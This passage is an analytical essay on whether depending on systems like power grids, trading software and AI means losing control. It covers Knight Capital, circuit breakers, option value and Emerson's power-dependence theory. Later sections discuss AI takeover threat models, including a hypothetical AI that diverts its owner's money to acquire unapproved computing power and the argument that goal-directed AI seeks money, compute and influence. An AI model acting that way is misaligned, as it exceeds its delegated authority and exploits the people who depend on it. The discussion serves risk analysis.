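Knight had written new software to send its customers' orders to the exchanges. Its technicians began installing it on eight servers on 27 July, but one technician missed the last server, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, that sent out small orders until it had filled a customer's large one. In 2005 programmers had moved the part that counted the shares already bought or sold, without testing whether the rest still worked. As a result, the function would now keep sending orders indefinitely. The new software used the same signal that had once switched the old function on.

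The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when Knight's systems began sending staff 97 emails that named the old function. The firm had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server started sending orders. Senior staff soon noticed a huge position building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the screen that showed the position did not display the limit.

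The technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began to malfunction as well. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes, though the SEC does not describe exactly how. By then it had turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, buying about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and selling $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

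Closing these positions cost Knight more than $460 million. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, because the prices of the others had not moved far enough to qualify for cancellation under the rules adopted after the Flash Crash. Knight survived with emergency money from investors and merged with another trading firm in 2013. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

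That rule, adopted by the SEC in November 2010, required brokers to have controls that would catch erroneous orders. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed a compliance certificate that stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. Regulators had identified the danger and changed the rules, but this did not help because Knight had mostly not put the required controls into practice.

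### How exchanges stop and correct trading

Exchanges have three main ways to limit the damage when trading goes wrong. They can halt the whole market, restrict the price of a single share, or cancel trades afterwards.

Circuit breakers halt the whole market. The SEC approved the first ones in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and they stopped trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points. The right threshold has been hard to find. In October 1997 the breakers closed the market after a fall of about 7 per cent, which many people thought too small to justify it. Regulators then raised the first threshold to 10 per cent, so the breakers were not triggered in the Flash Crash, when the Dow fell by about 9 per cent at most.

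Under rules the SEC approved after 2010, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent below. From 3:25 p.m., neither of these falls stops trading, but a fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

Price bands do the same job for individual shares. Computers calculate a share's average price over the past five minutes and reject any trade too far above or below it. For most large companies the limit is 5 per cent during the main part of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops on every exchange for at least five minutes, so orders can no longer move to another exchange as they did with Accenture.

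Of the three, only cancellation undoes trades that have already been made. In 2010 the exchanges chose the 60 per cent cut-off after the event, so traders could not have known which trades would stand. The thresholds are now mostly fixed in advance. They deliberately limit which trades can be cancelled, because a trader who buys shares from one person may already have sold them to another, and cancelling the purchase would leave that trader short.

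The circuit breakers had their first real test in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States. They stopped trading for 15 minutes on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, each time after a fall of 7 per cent, and each time the market reopened with an auction. The S&P 500 still finished all four days lower, by 12 per cent on the 16th. The halts could not remove the cause of the selling, but they gave investors time to think about what to do.

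*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the SEC's request, concluded that the halts had worked as intended. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts. But the gap between buying and selling prices also widened, according to Investment Executive, making trading more expensive. Exchanges are not neutral judges of their own safeguards, and four halts in ten days are a small sample. Still, the market reopened every time, and there was no widespread repeat of anything like the one-cent trades of 2010.

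Heavy trading left banks' back offices with a backlog of unsettled trades, which more than 50 institutions cleared in two joint exercises, on 28 March and 25 April. According to BusinessDay, they used procedures that nobody had tried outside training. Half a century after the Wednesday closures, people still had to clear the backlog together when the automatic system fell behind.

### Control, or only the power to interrupt

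Nobody could run this market by hand, but people can stop it and correct some errors. Whether that counts as control is debatable.

A sceptic would compare the power to halt trading to a train's emergency brake, which lets passengers stop the train but not drive it. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, even the halt was triggered by a computer. Chin and colleagues require a working control loop, but people did none of the sensing, deciding or acting during the worst seconds of the crash, and they needed several months to explain what had happened. On this reading, people can still interrupt the market but have lost control of what it does between interruptions.

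The other reading is that people control the market by setting its rules in advance, just as a person who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of a room without deciding when the boiler comes on. People decided how far prices may fall before trading stops, and they changed those limits when they worked badly. They can still correct the system, but doing so takes months or years. Regulators investigated the Flash Crash, found that exchanges had responded in different ways, and introduced common price bands and a lower threshold for halting the market. Chin and colleagues allow for this kind of control when they say that control holds at some level.

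The second reading fits the stock market better, since people wanted it to stop behaving as it had in 2010 and largely succeeded. But this works only because pausing the market does little harm. Investors lose little if they cannot trade for 15 minutes, and in September 2001 the New York exchange stayed closed for four trading days. A hospital's electricity supply or a country's card payments could not stop for that long without serious harm. Correction is also slow. The present thresholds took more than 20 years and several attempts to reach, and each attempt followed a day when the old ones had failed.

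Knight's 45 minutes suggest that the power to interrupt a system is not enough by itself. Its staff could have disconnected the system, and they had far longer to do so than anyone had in the Flash Crash. But they didn't understand the fault and, as the SEC pointed out, had no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Stopping would also have interrupted the orders Knight was handling for a large part of the market. An automatic limit would have acted without anyone having to understand the problem, although somebody would have had to set it sensibly and check that it worked.

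### AI and shared suppliers

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fairly simple instructions, and investigators could eventually read the code and see what had happened. Central banks now worry about trading systems that learn their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. It also said that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. The committee did not claim that AI had already caused a crash.

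Circuit breakers would probably help with the first danger, since they respond to falling prices whatever the cause. They offer less protection against the failure of a shared supplier. The committee was concerned that many financial firms might come to rely on a few AI providers and be unable to switch quickly if one failed. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the major economies' financial authorities, raised the same concern in October 2025 and found that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI. Without better information, authorities may not learn how many firms share a supplier until it fails.

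Finance already relies heavily on shared institutions such as DTCC, but regulators know which ones they are and supervise them closely. An AI company that sells the same model to hundreds of banks may have no such supervisor. If the company failed, an exchange could halt trading to stop a panic, but the banks would still be without the model when trading resumed.

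## Why being unable to go back need not mean losing control

Governments and exchanges have often changed systems their countries could not do without. Denmark cut nitrogen pollution without giving up fertiliser, and American exchanges rewrote their rules after the Flash Crash. Sceptics conclude that Butler was wrong to infer servitude from the inability to go back, and they offer three independent arguments.

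### Changing a system without stopping it

A pilot halfway across the Atlantic cannot stop the aeroplane or get out, so she depends on it completely until she lands. Her passengers depend on it just as much, but only she controls where it goes. Something other than dependence must therefore determine who is in control.

A country that cannot stop its electricity grid has to accept electricity in general, but it can still refuse coal power, a particular tariff or a new line of pylons. Butler's defenders disagree, holding that whoever cannot stop a system cannot refuse what it does. Yet Britain gave up coal power while still depending on its grid. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the British set a goal and achieved it through the system they depended on. Going back to gaslight was another possible goal, but hardly anyone wanted it.

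A critic can reply that people who cannot leave have less power to insist on changes. A software supplier will probably listen more closely to a bank that could switch next month than to one that could not. The economist Albert Hirschman found in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that being able to leave can either weaken or strengthen customers' influence. He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had moved to the lorries, and the railway could count on the state to cover its losses. People with nowhere else to go have more reason to demand improvements, but Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave.

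A society that can't give up a technology can often keep some bargaining power by changing suppliers. Britain could drop its coal generators because gas plants and wind farms could replace them. It would have been in a much weaker position if one company had owned every power station. So the number of alternative suppliers may matter more than whether anyone could return to the old method.

### Dependence that increases control

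If control is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, electricity has greatly increased it. A surgeon can operate at night, a pharmacist can keep insulin cold and a dry city can pump water from deep underground. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on the forces that shape history, makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution, citing the moon landings and the eradication of smallpox as projects that people conceived and carried out. The moon landings were possible only for a society that had given up its freedom to live without machines.

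Electricity also put some things out of reach, including an ordinary life in a city without it. Sceptics believe that the gains are much larger, but they cannot show this by counting goals, because nobody knows how to count them. The philosopher Charles Taylor raised the same problem about freedom in 1979 by comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion, but it had so few traffic lights that people there were probably stopped by them less often than people in London. Counting restrictions might therefore make Albania the freer country, which is absurd, since worship matters far more to people than waiting at a junction. Losing the option of ordinary city life without electricity likewise seems much less important than gaining light, refrigeration and clean water.

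Most Old Order Amish communities in North America refuse to connect their homes to the public grid, partly to limit their ties with the outside world. They show that a small group can go without a technology even when the society around it no longer can. But their independence is only partial, because they can still use hospitals that run on the grid.

The gain in control also disappears when the system fails. People who depend on electricity can do more than their ancestors on almost every day, but in a long blackout they can do less, because their ancestors had wells, stoves and candles. Dependence increases control only if failures are rare and fairly short.

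The same reasoning appears in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" means a risk of extinction or a comparable disaster). In the scenario it describes, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to them. The systems also become able to manipulate situations to take over decisions that nobody gave them. People then lose control of the future, and it turns out badly by human standards.

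The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people, even when it makes many decisions while carrying out their will. An airline does not lose control of its business by letting a program schedule its crews, and it probably gains some control because more of its flights leave on time.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts quotes in support of the opposing view, wrote in 2014 that people would find it increasingly difficult to "directly control" a world in which machines did nearly all productive work, including management and investment. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that people would lose control, since the shareholders of a large company do not directly control it but can replace its directors.

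The counterargument is good evidence about software that does what its owners want, and nearly all familiar software does so or fails in ways they can eventually recognise. It provides little evidence about systems that make decisions nobody delegated to them. Anyone who expects AI to do that can accept the point about the airline and still be worried.

### Did anyone ever control the long run?

Some sceptics go further and say that humanity never had control of its future, so AI cannot take it away. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, points out that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that large states, slavery and more disease should follow. He argues that no generation can choose the future as long as groups compete strongly or societies drift at random, so it is unclear what people mean when they fear "losing control"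 of it.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the fullest version of this argument and explains how farming could spread without anyone choosing it. Farmers got more food from the same amount of land than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. The foragers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. He uses "evolutionary future" for any future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

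People's values also change without anyone's permission. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want long after its training, and that a powerful AI would therefore probably kill everyone. Hanson thinks this argument proves far too much, because it also applies to our human descendants. He points out that culture and natural selection will change them, so we cannot predict what they will want either, and they will be much more powerful than we are.

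Some people told Hanson that AI might change faster than human descendants would, or that human desires are harder to alter. He replied that culture already changes people quickly and makes their desires quite pliable. Even if he is right, the drift of human values is a reason to worry about our descendants as well as AI. His more useful point for the sceptics is that influence need not all come at the start. People may have a long period in which to respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like, which would be a form of redirection.

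Edward Lee writes in *Are We Losing Control?* that 40 years of writing software led him to doubt human control. He used to regard his programs as his own creations. He now thinks that the tools, languages and older programs an engineer works with affect the result more than the engineer's decisions do, and that users then determine which products survive. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who said that builders in Brittany copy the fishing boats that come back, so one could say that the sea designs them.

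Lee concludes that we are not losing control, because "we can't lose what we don't have". Yet he also believes that laws, incentives and public education can nudge technology in a better direction. These claims do not fit together very well, because if people can nudge technology now, they have some influence over it that they could lose.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, leave even less room for choice. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They cite inventions that different people made at about the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues admit that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas could do the same job.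 Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people have steered technology before. Wind and solar power could not at first compete with fossil fuels, but public subsidies and private investors kept them going until they could. He also notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, which suggests that societies do not always adopt inventions that seem obvious. Drago has his own company and hopes to persuade engineers to build AI that assists workers, so he is not neutral either.

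Barnett and colleagues concede that, even if they are right about which technologies will arrive, governments may be able to regulate how people use them. Such regulation is much of what control of a technology means in practice. Denmark, for example, decided how much synthetic fertiliser its farmers could spread, even though it had no say in whether anyone invented it.

*The Choice Transition* gives a more believable picture, in which people steer events well on a small or medium scale and badly on the largest. They can plan a building or vaccinate a country, but they have little idea how to bring about the international politics they would like to see in fifty years. A city council, for example, controls its buses, and it could lose that control to a system it could neither correct nor replace. So although probably nobody steers history, that does not show that people have no control to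 lose to AI.

Garfinkel does not think that being unable to go back shows a loss of control. He wants people to say more precisely what they fear, and suggests one possibility is that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. His example is *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. These people may have about as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but much less over their own lives.

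One reader replied to Garfinkel that AI might take away humanity's *potential* to control its future, even if humanity has never had actual control. A guardian who spends a child's inheritance takes something from her, although she has never managed the money herself. Garfinkel had already suggested that humanity might miss a rare opportunity to take charge. Another reader raised the stronger possibility that, if AI is going to take control of the future one way or another, shaping that change is humanity's only chance to control its future.

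Both replies work only if humanity could really gain such control. Assadi thinks it might, and names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future:

- a world government that bans harmful but profitable practices;
- strong agreements among states or other powerful groups;
- defences good enough for a community to ignore its rivals.

Assadi adds that advanced AI could help a society keep its chosen course. People die and their successors disagree with them, whereas AI systems need not age, and people might be able to reset any whose goals had drifted. He does not estimate how likely any of this is. But if each of the three had an even chance of appearing when the others had not, the chance that none appeared would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight.

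Competition might also do less damage than Assadi fears. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could concentrate power in a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials, but finds little reason to think they would lose power too, as long as the AI systems had no unintended aims. Only a few dozen people would control the leading countries and companies, and they would have to compete very hard, or let their culture drift very far, to disempower themselves. If so, some humans would keep control of the future, even if most people did not.

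### What the way back is worth

Losing a choice can harm even someone who would never have used it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this for wilderness that a government might develop. The government can preserve the land now and still build on it later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving the land has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. This holds even if the government cares only about the average result and not about risk. The economist Claude Henry published similar work the same year.

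The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the narrower term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible step. Delay has this value only if the step's consequences are uncertain and the decision-maker can learn more about them by waiting.

An example with invented numbers shows how much being able to go back can be worth. Suppose a country is considering letting AI systems run its tax office. Adoption brings an immediate gain of 10. After some years, the country finds out how well the systems work. With probability 0.6 they work well and bring another 20, and with probability 0.4 they work badly and cause a loss of 30.

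If the country cannot go back, it must accept either result, and adoption is worth 10 + (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 30) = 10 on average. If it can go back at no cost, it avoids the loss of 30 by doing so when the system works badly, and adoption is worth 10 + (0.6 × 20) = 22 on average. So the ability to go back is worth 12, which is more than irreversible adoption is worth.

Now suppose that the country cannot go back but can change the system while it keeps running, and that this limits the loss to 5. Irreversible adoption is then worth 10 + (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 5) = 20. A free way back would raise this to 22, so having one now adds only 2. In this example, being able to change the system provides most of the benefit that people might expect from being able to go back.

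Redirection also affects whether the country should wait. Suppose it could watch a neighbour try the system first. It would miss the immediate gain of 10 but would adopt only if the system worked well, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 on average. Waiting is therefore better than adopting irreversibly now, which is worth 10 on average. But if the country can redirect the system, adopting now is worth 20 and it has no reason to wait.

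The example makes going back look better than it usually is, because going back usually causes losses of its own. If a country could limit its loss to 5 by changing the system, it would not accept a loss of 6 to return to the old method, so the option to return would be worth nothing. In the extreme case of electricity, giving it up would do far more harm than almost any fault in the grid, so a country loses very little by being unable to do so.

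All this assumes that someone notices the bad outcome and can change the system, and that nobody can stop them. If nobody notices, the country won't go back even if it can, and it suffers the full loss of 30. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their system, but they missed the early warnings. Being able to go back therefore doesn't remove the need to check how well a system works.

If people notice the problem but cannot change the system, the way back is again worth 12. Suppose instead that redirection limits the loss to 5 half the time and otherwise fails completely. The average loss in the bad case is then 17.5, so a way back that avoids it is worth 0.4 × 17.5 = 7.

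| If the system works badly, redirection | Irreversible adoption | Reversible adoption | Value of the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| is impossible | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| succeeds half the time | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| always limits the loss to 5 | 20 | 22 | 2 |

People who know how to change the system may also find that others will not allow it. A contractor might refuse because it profits from the present arrangement, or a minister because she approved it. Either would probably also oppose a return to the old method, so a way back helps only if it can be used without their consent. People who see AI as a normal technology expect that its users will be able to notice and correct its faults, much as people have with earlier technologies. If they are right, losing the way back will usually do little harm.

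### People who inherit the dependence

The tax office example treats the country as one person, who adopts the system and later lives with the result. If forty years pass in between, the people who live with the result may have had no part in the decision. The first generation gains 10. The next either gains 20 or loses 30, and with the example's probabilities the average is zero. A free way back would be worth 12 to the second generation and nothing to the first, so the first has no selfish reason to pay for one.

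Butler's side has a better argument than his own. If the first adopters' choice binds everyone who comes later, it takes control away from people who had no say, though the adopters themselves may have chosen freely, understood the risks and kept full control of their own affairs.

The founders of the United States worried about this when they wrote laws they expected to last. John Adams, whom Assadi quotes, predicted in 1787 that American institutions would survive for thousands of years, and warned that if they began wrongly, they might never return to the right path except by accident. Two years later, Thomas Jefferson proposed in a letter to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Madison objected that the living also benefit from improvements the dead leave behind, and may fairly inherit some obligations with them.

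Madison's objection also applies to technology. A generation that refuses electricity binds its successors too, because they grow up without hospitals that can operate at night. No generation can leave every choice open, and it would be odd to conclude that every generation has taken control from its children. A more reasonable test is whether the children can change what they inherit. Someone born in Britain in 1990 never agreed to depend on electricity, but she had been able to vote for 16 years by the time the last coal-fired power station closed.

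In the example, giving the second generation the power to redirect the system raises its average result from zero to 10, nearly as much as a free way back would. That power requires people who understand the system, suppliers who can replace the present one and a legal right to make changes. The first generation would have to pay for much of this and might never need it. It could easily save the money and let the expertise disappear, leaving its successors with a system they could neither abandon nor change.

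## Depending on something that pursues aims of its own

A power grid cannot take advantage of the people who need it. It loses some electricity as heat in its wires, but that loss does not grow when a country has no other source of power. The company that owns the wires, however, could charge more once its customers had no other supply, which is largely why governments regulate electricity prices.

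An AI system that pursued aims of its own might behave more like a power company than like the company's wires. Its owner would depend on something that could notice the dependence and exploit it. Fertiliser and electricity pose this danger only if people create it, so AI might differ from them in kind in this respect.

### How one party's need becomes another's power

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) explained how one person's need gives another person power. He thought his colleagues were wrong to rank the members of a community from most to least powerful, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. Power belongs to a relationship, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom.

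In Emerson's theory, B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can provide, and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. An employee who could take a similar job across the street depends less on her employer than one who would have to move to another city. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome if A tried. Emerson treats the two quantities as equal:

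*Pab = Dba*

A's power over B (*Pab*) equals B's dependence on A (*Dba*), and B's power over A (*Pba*) equals A's dependence on B (*Dab*). If each needs the other equally, neither has the advantage, but both still have power. Two people who need each other badly can each demand a great deal.

Emerson gave no units for either quantity, so the equation cannot produce a number, but it shows what makes power rise or fall. In his example, two children, A and B, have only each other to play with and take turns fairly. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not B. B has not changed, but A now needs him less, and Emerson expected A to get his way more often over time.

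B has four ways to restore the balance. He can lose interest in playing, find other playmates, make A value his company more by looking up to A, or join forces with the third child so that A has to deal with them both. Electricity customers have mostly relied on the last method. One household has no influence over the company that owns the wires, but households acting together through a government can cap its prices.

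Emerson also noticed that the weaker party may change its values so that meeting the other side's demands hurts less, which he called "cost reduction". The imbalance remains, and the next demand may be worse. This weakens the sceptics' evidence that few people say they have lost control to electricity or computerised finance, because people who had adjusted to a real loss of control might not say so either.

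The sceptics have better evidence in the case of the grid. Emerson wrote about relations between actors, by which he meant people and groups, and he held that A's power shows only when A demands something that B would rather not give. Grids don't make demands, and neither did Butler's steam engines, though many people depended on them. On Emerson's account, the Victorians were in the power of coal owners and railway companies, and the engines had no power over anyone.

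### How much an owner would put up with

An AI system might exploit its owner's dependence on it. Suppose a haulage company lets an AI system schedule its lorries, order its fuel and pay its contractors. After some years, the system starts diverting some of the company's money to a purpose of its own. The purpose need not be sinister, since a system that pursued only punctual deliveries might spend the money on extra computing power that nobody had approved.

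Stopping the operation would cost the company $900 million, because its dispatchers left long ago and its customers would leave while it trained replacements. The company values $110 next year the same as $100 today (a discount rate of 10 per cent), so losing a fixed sum every year for ever is as bad as losing ten times that sum now. It therefore loses less by putting up with the system than by stopping, unless the system is diverting more than $90 million a year.

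Suppose the company could switch to a rival's system for $50 million. The company's *exit cost*, meaning what it loses by stopping or replacing the system, whichever is cheaper, falls from $900 million to $50 million, and the most it would tolerate falls to $5 million a year. Going back to human dispatchers would be as ruinous as before, but the limit would stay at $5 million even if going back were impossible.

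Butler considered only how hard it would be to go back to manual work. For an owner who fears exploitation, that difficulty stops mattering once there is a substitute that is easier to switch to. A company can therefore protect itself fairly well without preserving any manual skills, provided that the substitute is real.

A substitute may have problems too. If the rival's system also diverted $2 million a year, that would be equivalent to losing another $20 million today, and the exit cost would rise to $70 million. If every product on the market used the same underlying model, with the same tendency to divert money, switching would not reduce the losses.

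| What the company could switch to | Exit cost | Most it would tolerate each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it would have to stop | $900 million | $90 million |
| A system that diverts nothing | $50 million | $5 million |
| A system that diverts $2 million a year | $70 million | $7 million |
| Only products with the same fault | $900 million | $90 million |

The company would also have to pay to keep a replacement available, perhaps through a standing contract with the rival. If the company thought there was a one-in-ten chance that its system would take as much as it could get away with, a replacement that diverted nothing would save it an average of 0.1 × ($90 million − $5 million) = $8.5 million a year. That saving is a kind of option value, and the company could reasonably spend up to that much a year to keep the replacement ready.

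The calculation measures everything in money, but a hospital or an army might refuse to tolerate some kinds of diversion at any price. It also assumes that the amount diverted stays the same from year to year. An owner who expected it to grow would leave sooner. The least realistic assumption may be that the owner knows how much is missing.

A company can also tolerate a loss without losing control. Shops put up with some theft because more guards would cost more than the stolen goods, but they still run their own business. The haulage company keeps control, as Chin and colleagues define it, as long as it can set goals and reliably achieve them, even if it pays too much to do so. The danger is that the system may be able to demand something other than money. A company willing to give up $90 million a year might also agree to drop a safety check or abandon a line of business, and then it would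 be changing its goals to suit the system.

### Being at someone's mercy

Butler thought that people who could not give up their machines had become their servants. In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued instead that the main problem with automation is that people remain the masters. He drew on a story that the German philosopher Hegel told in 1807. In Hegel's story, a master has a slave do all his work and comes to depend on him, while the slave gains skill and confidence by working on things himself. Coeckelbergh argued that automation threatens to make people "vulnerable, alienated, and automated masters". They are vulnerable because they need the machines, and alienated because the machines do the work that used to connect people with the natural world.

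Coeckelbergh rejects the objection that the master still works because he has to keep the machines running. Supervising a machine is not work in his sense of mixing one's labour with nature, but repairing it is, because repair takes practical knowledge. This distinction fits the electricity and finance cases quite well, since the people who could change those systems were generally those who knew how to fix them. Knight Capital's staff, who watched a system they did not understand, were much closer to Hegel's master.

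Coeckelbergh himself came to doubt that the terms "master" and "slave" describe people's relations with technology well. He thought they were more useful for drawing attention to relations between people, such as who gains power from automation and who loses a job. He is probably right about older machines. Hegel's slave is a person with his own wishes who might refuse to work or ask for something in return. A generator may break down, but it will never refuse to work, so its owner is vulnerable to failure without being at anyone's mercy.

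In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes being at someone's mercy as *domination*, which means being subject to another agent's power to interfere at will, whether or not the agent uses it. A slave whose kindly master never gives him an unwelcome order is still dominated, because he can live as he likes only while the master's mood lasts, and he has good reason to keep the master happy. Pettit held that only agents, including companies and states, can dominate, so an impersonal system or network cannot.

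Interference is not domination if the people subject to it can force it to serve their interests. Taxpayers, for example, have to pay what their government charges, but they can vote the government out and challenge it in court. Similarly, a bank that depends on one AI supplier is less dominated if a contract fixes the price and a regulator enforces the contract.

Some philosophers think Pettit's test for domination is too easily met. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that any large enough group of people could band together against anyone else, so if the possibility of interference is enough, everyone is always dominated and nobody can be free. Butler's inference has much the same fault. Pettit's defenders can answer that a crowd would first have to organise itself, while a master already has everything he needs to interfere. An AI system that ran a country's payments would resemble the master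 in this respect, because it could interfere without recruiting anyone.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what would happen to people if AI systems sought and gained a great deal of power. He distinguishes three ways in which people might be worse off:

- *domination*, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do;
- *incapacitation*, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives, including the ability to get food and shelter or to form social connections;
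- *disenfranchisement*, in which humans lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

The word "illegitimate" matters because power over people does not always harm them. A good basketball coach decides how her players train and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and benefit from it. Bales thinks that AI systems that controlled armies and economies, and had no concern for human flourishing, would probably dominate people in Pettit's sense even if they never gave an order. He focuses mostly on the harder question of whether they would use that power.

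Bales writes about systems that actively seize power, but his three categories also help show what dependence can do by itself. Dependence can cause incapacitation when the system fails, as in a long blackout, whether or not anyone intended the failure.

Dependence alone cannot produce domination, which also requires an agent able to interfere. It cannot produce disenfranchisement either, since people may keep their say over a system they cannot do without, as Britain did when it gave up coal. But if such an agent exists, or people do lose their say, dependence makes the harm more serious, just as a bullying landlord has more power over a tenant who has nowhere else to live.

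### When the supplier holds the power

A firm that depends on AI might be at the mercy of the company that supplies the system or of the system itself. The supplier is the more familiar worry, and nobody doubts that companies have aims and can bargain.

In August 2026 OpenAI showed how quickly a supplier can threaten to leave. Cursor, which programmers use to write code with AI, offers models from several companies and had used OpenAI's for nearly four years. On 14 August, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX had already absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

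Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end the contract. It said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken them before. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, which gave Cursor 76 days to prepare. It said it would provide no new models in the meantime.

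Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Many firms probably also think of their AI suppliers as they think of the electricity company, although an electricity company usually has a legal duty to serve its customers and does not normally compete with its customers' owners.

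Truell also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Programmers who wanted them could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts or used Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. A co-founder of Anthropic, another of Cursor's suppliers, promised to keep adding computing power for its models there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. In Emerson's terms, Cursor depended little on OpenAI because it could get much the same thing elsewhere, so OpenAI had little power over it.

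OpenAI never carried out its threat. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers every model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family. OpenAI said that in return it obtained stronger protections on how people may use its models and what the models produce. Neither side disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

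It is hard to tell who gave way. OpenAI may have got the assurances it wanted, in which case even a supplier with 5 per cent of the traffic had some influence. But OpenAI may also have needed the deal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports two guesses by the news site TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would rent space in its data centres, as Anthropic already did. Nobody has confirmed either. If they are right, each company had something the other wanted, and Emerson would have expected them to settle.

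The case is mildly reassuring about firms in Cursor's position, but less so about a firm whose whole operation runs on one supplier's model and which might need a year to replace it. That firm could do little with 76 days' notice except negotiate. The supplier could demand something other than money, such as access to the firm's data or a promise never to buy from a rival.

Cursor also found that a substitute can create a new dependence. It had built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which meant it could rely less on American suppliers. Then two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, and Cursor told them that it would look into phasing such models out, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Moonshot had published the Kimi model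 for others to adapt, so the pressure came from politicians rather than from Moonshot. In the haulage example, a company would have to ask whether anyone could take away its $50 million replacement when it was needed.

Firms have depended on powerful suppliers for centuries, and have learned to protect themselves with contracts, second suppliers and competition law. An AI supplier has an unusual advantage because its system may be making its customers' decisions. The supplier would have a clear interest in exploiting those customers, and could do so from inside their operations by training the system to favour the supplier's own products or to make leaving seem harder than it is.

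### When the AI system might hold it

The other possibility is that the system has aims that neither its owner nor its supplier chose. Bales sets out the usual argument for expecting this. Some AI systems will choose actions in order to promote a goal, either because designers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so many of these systems will try to get more of them. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system's goals are the ones its designers intended.

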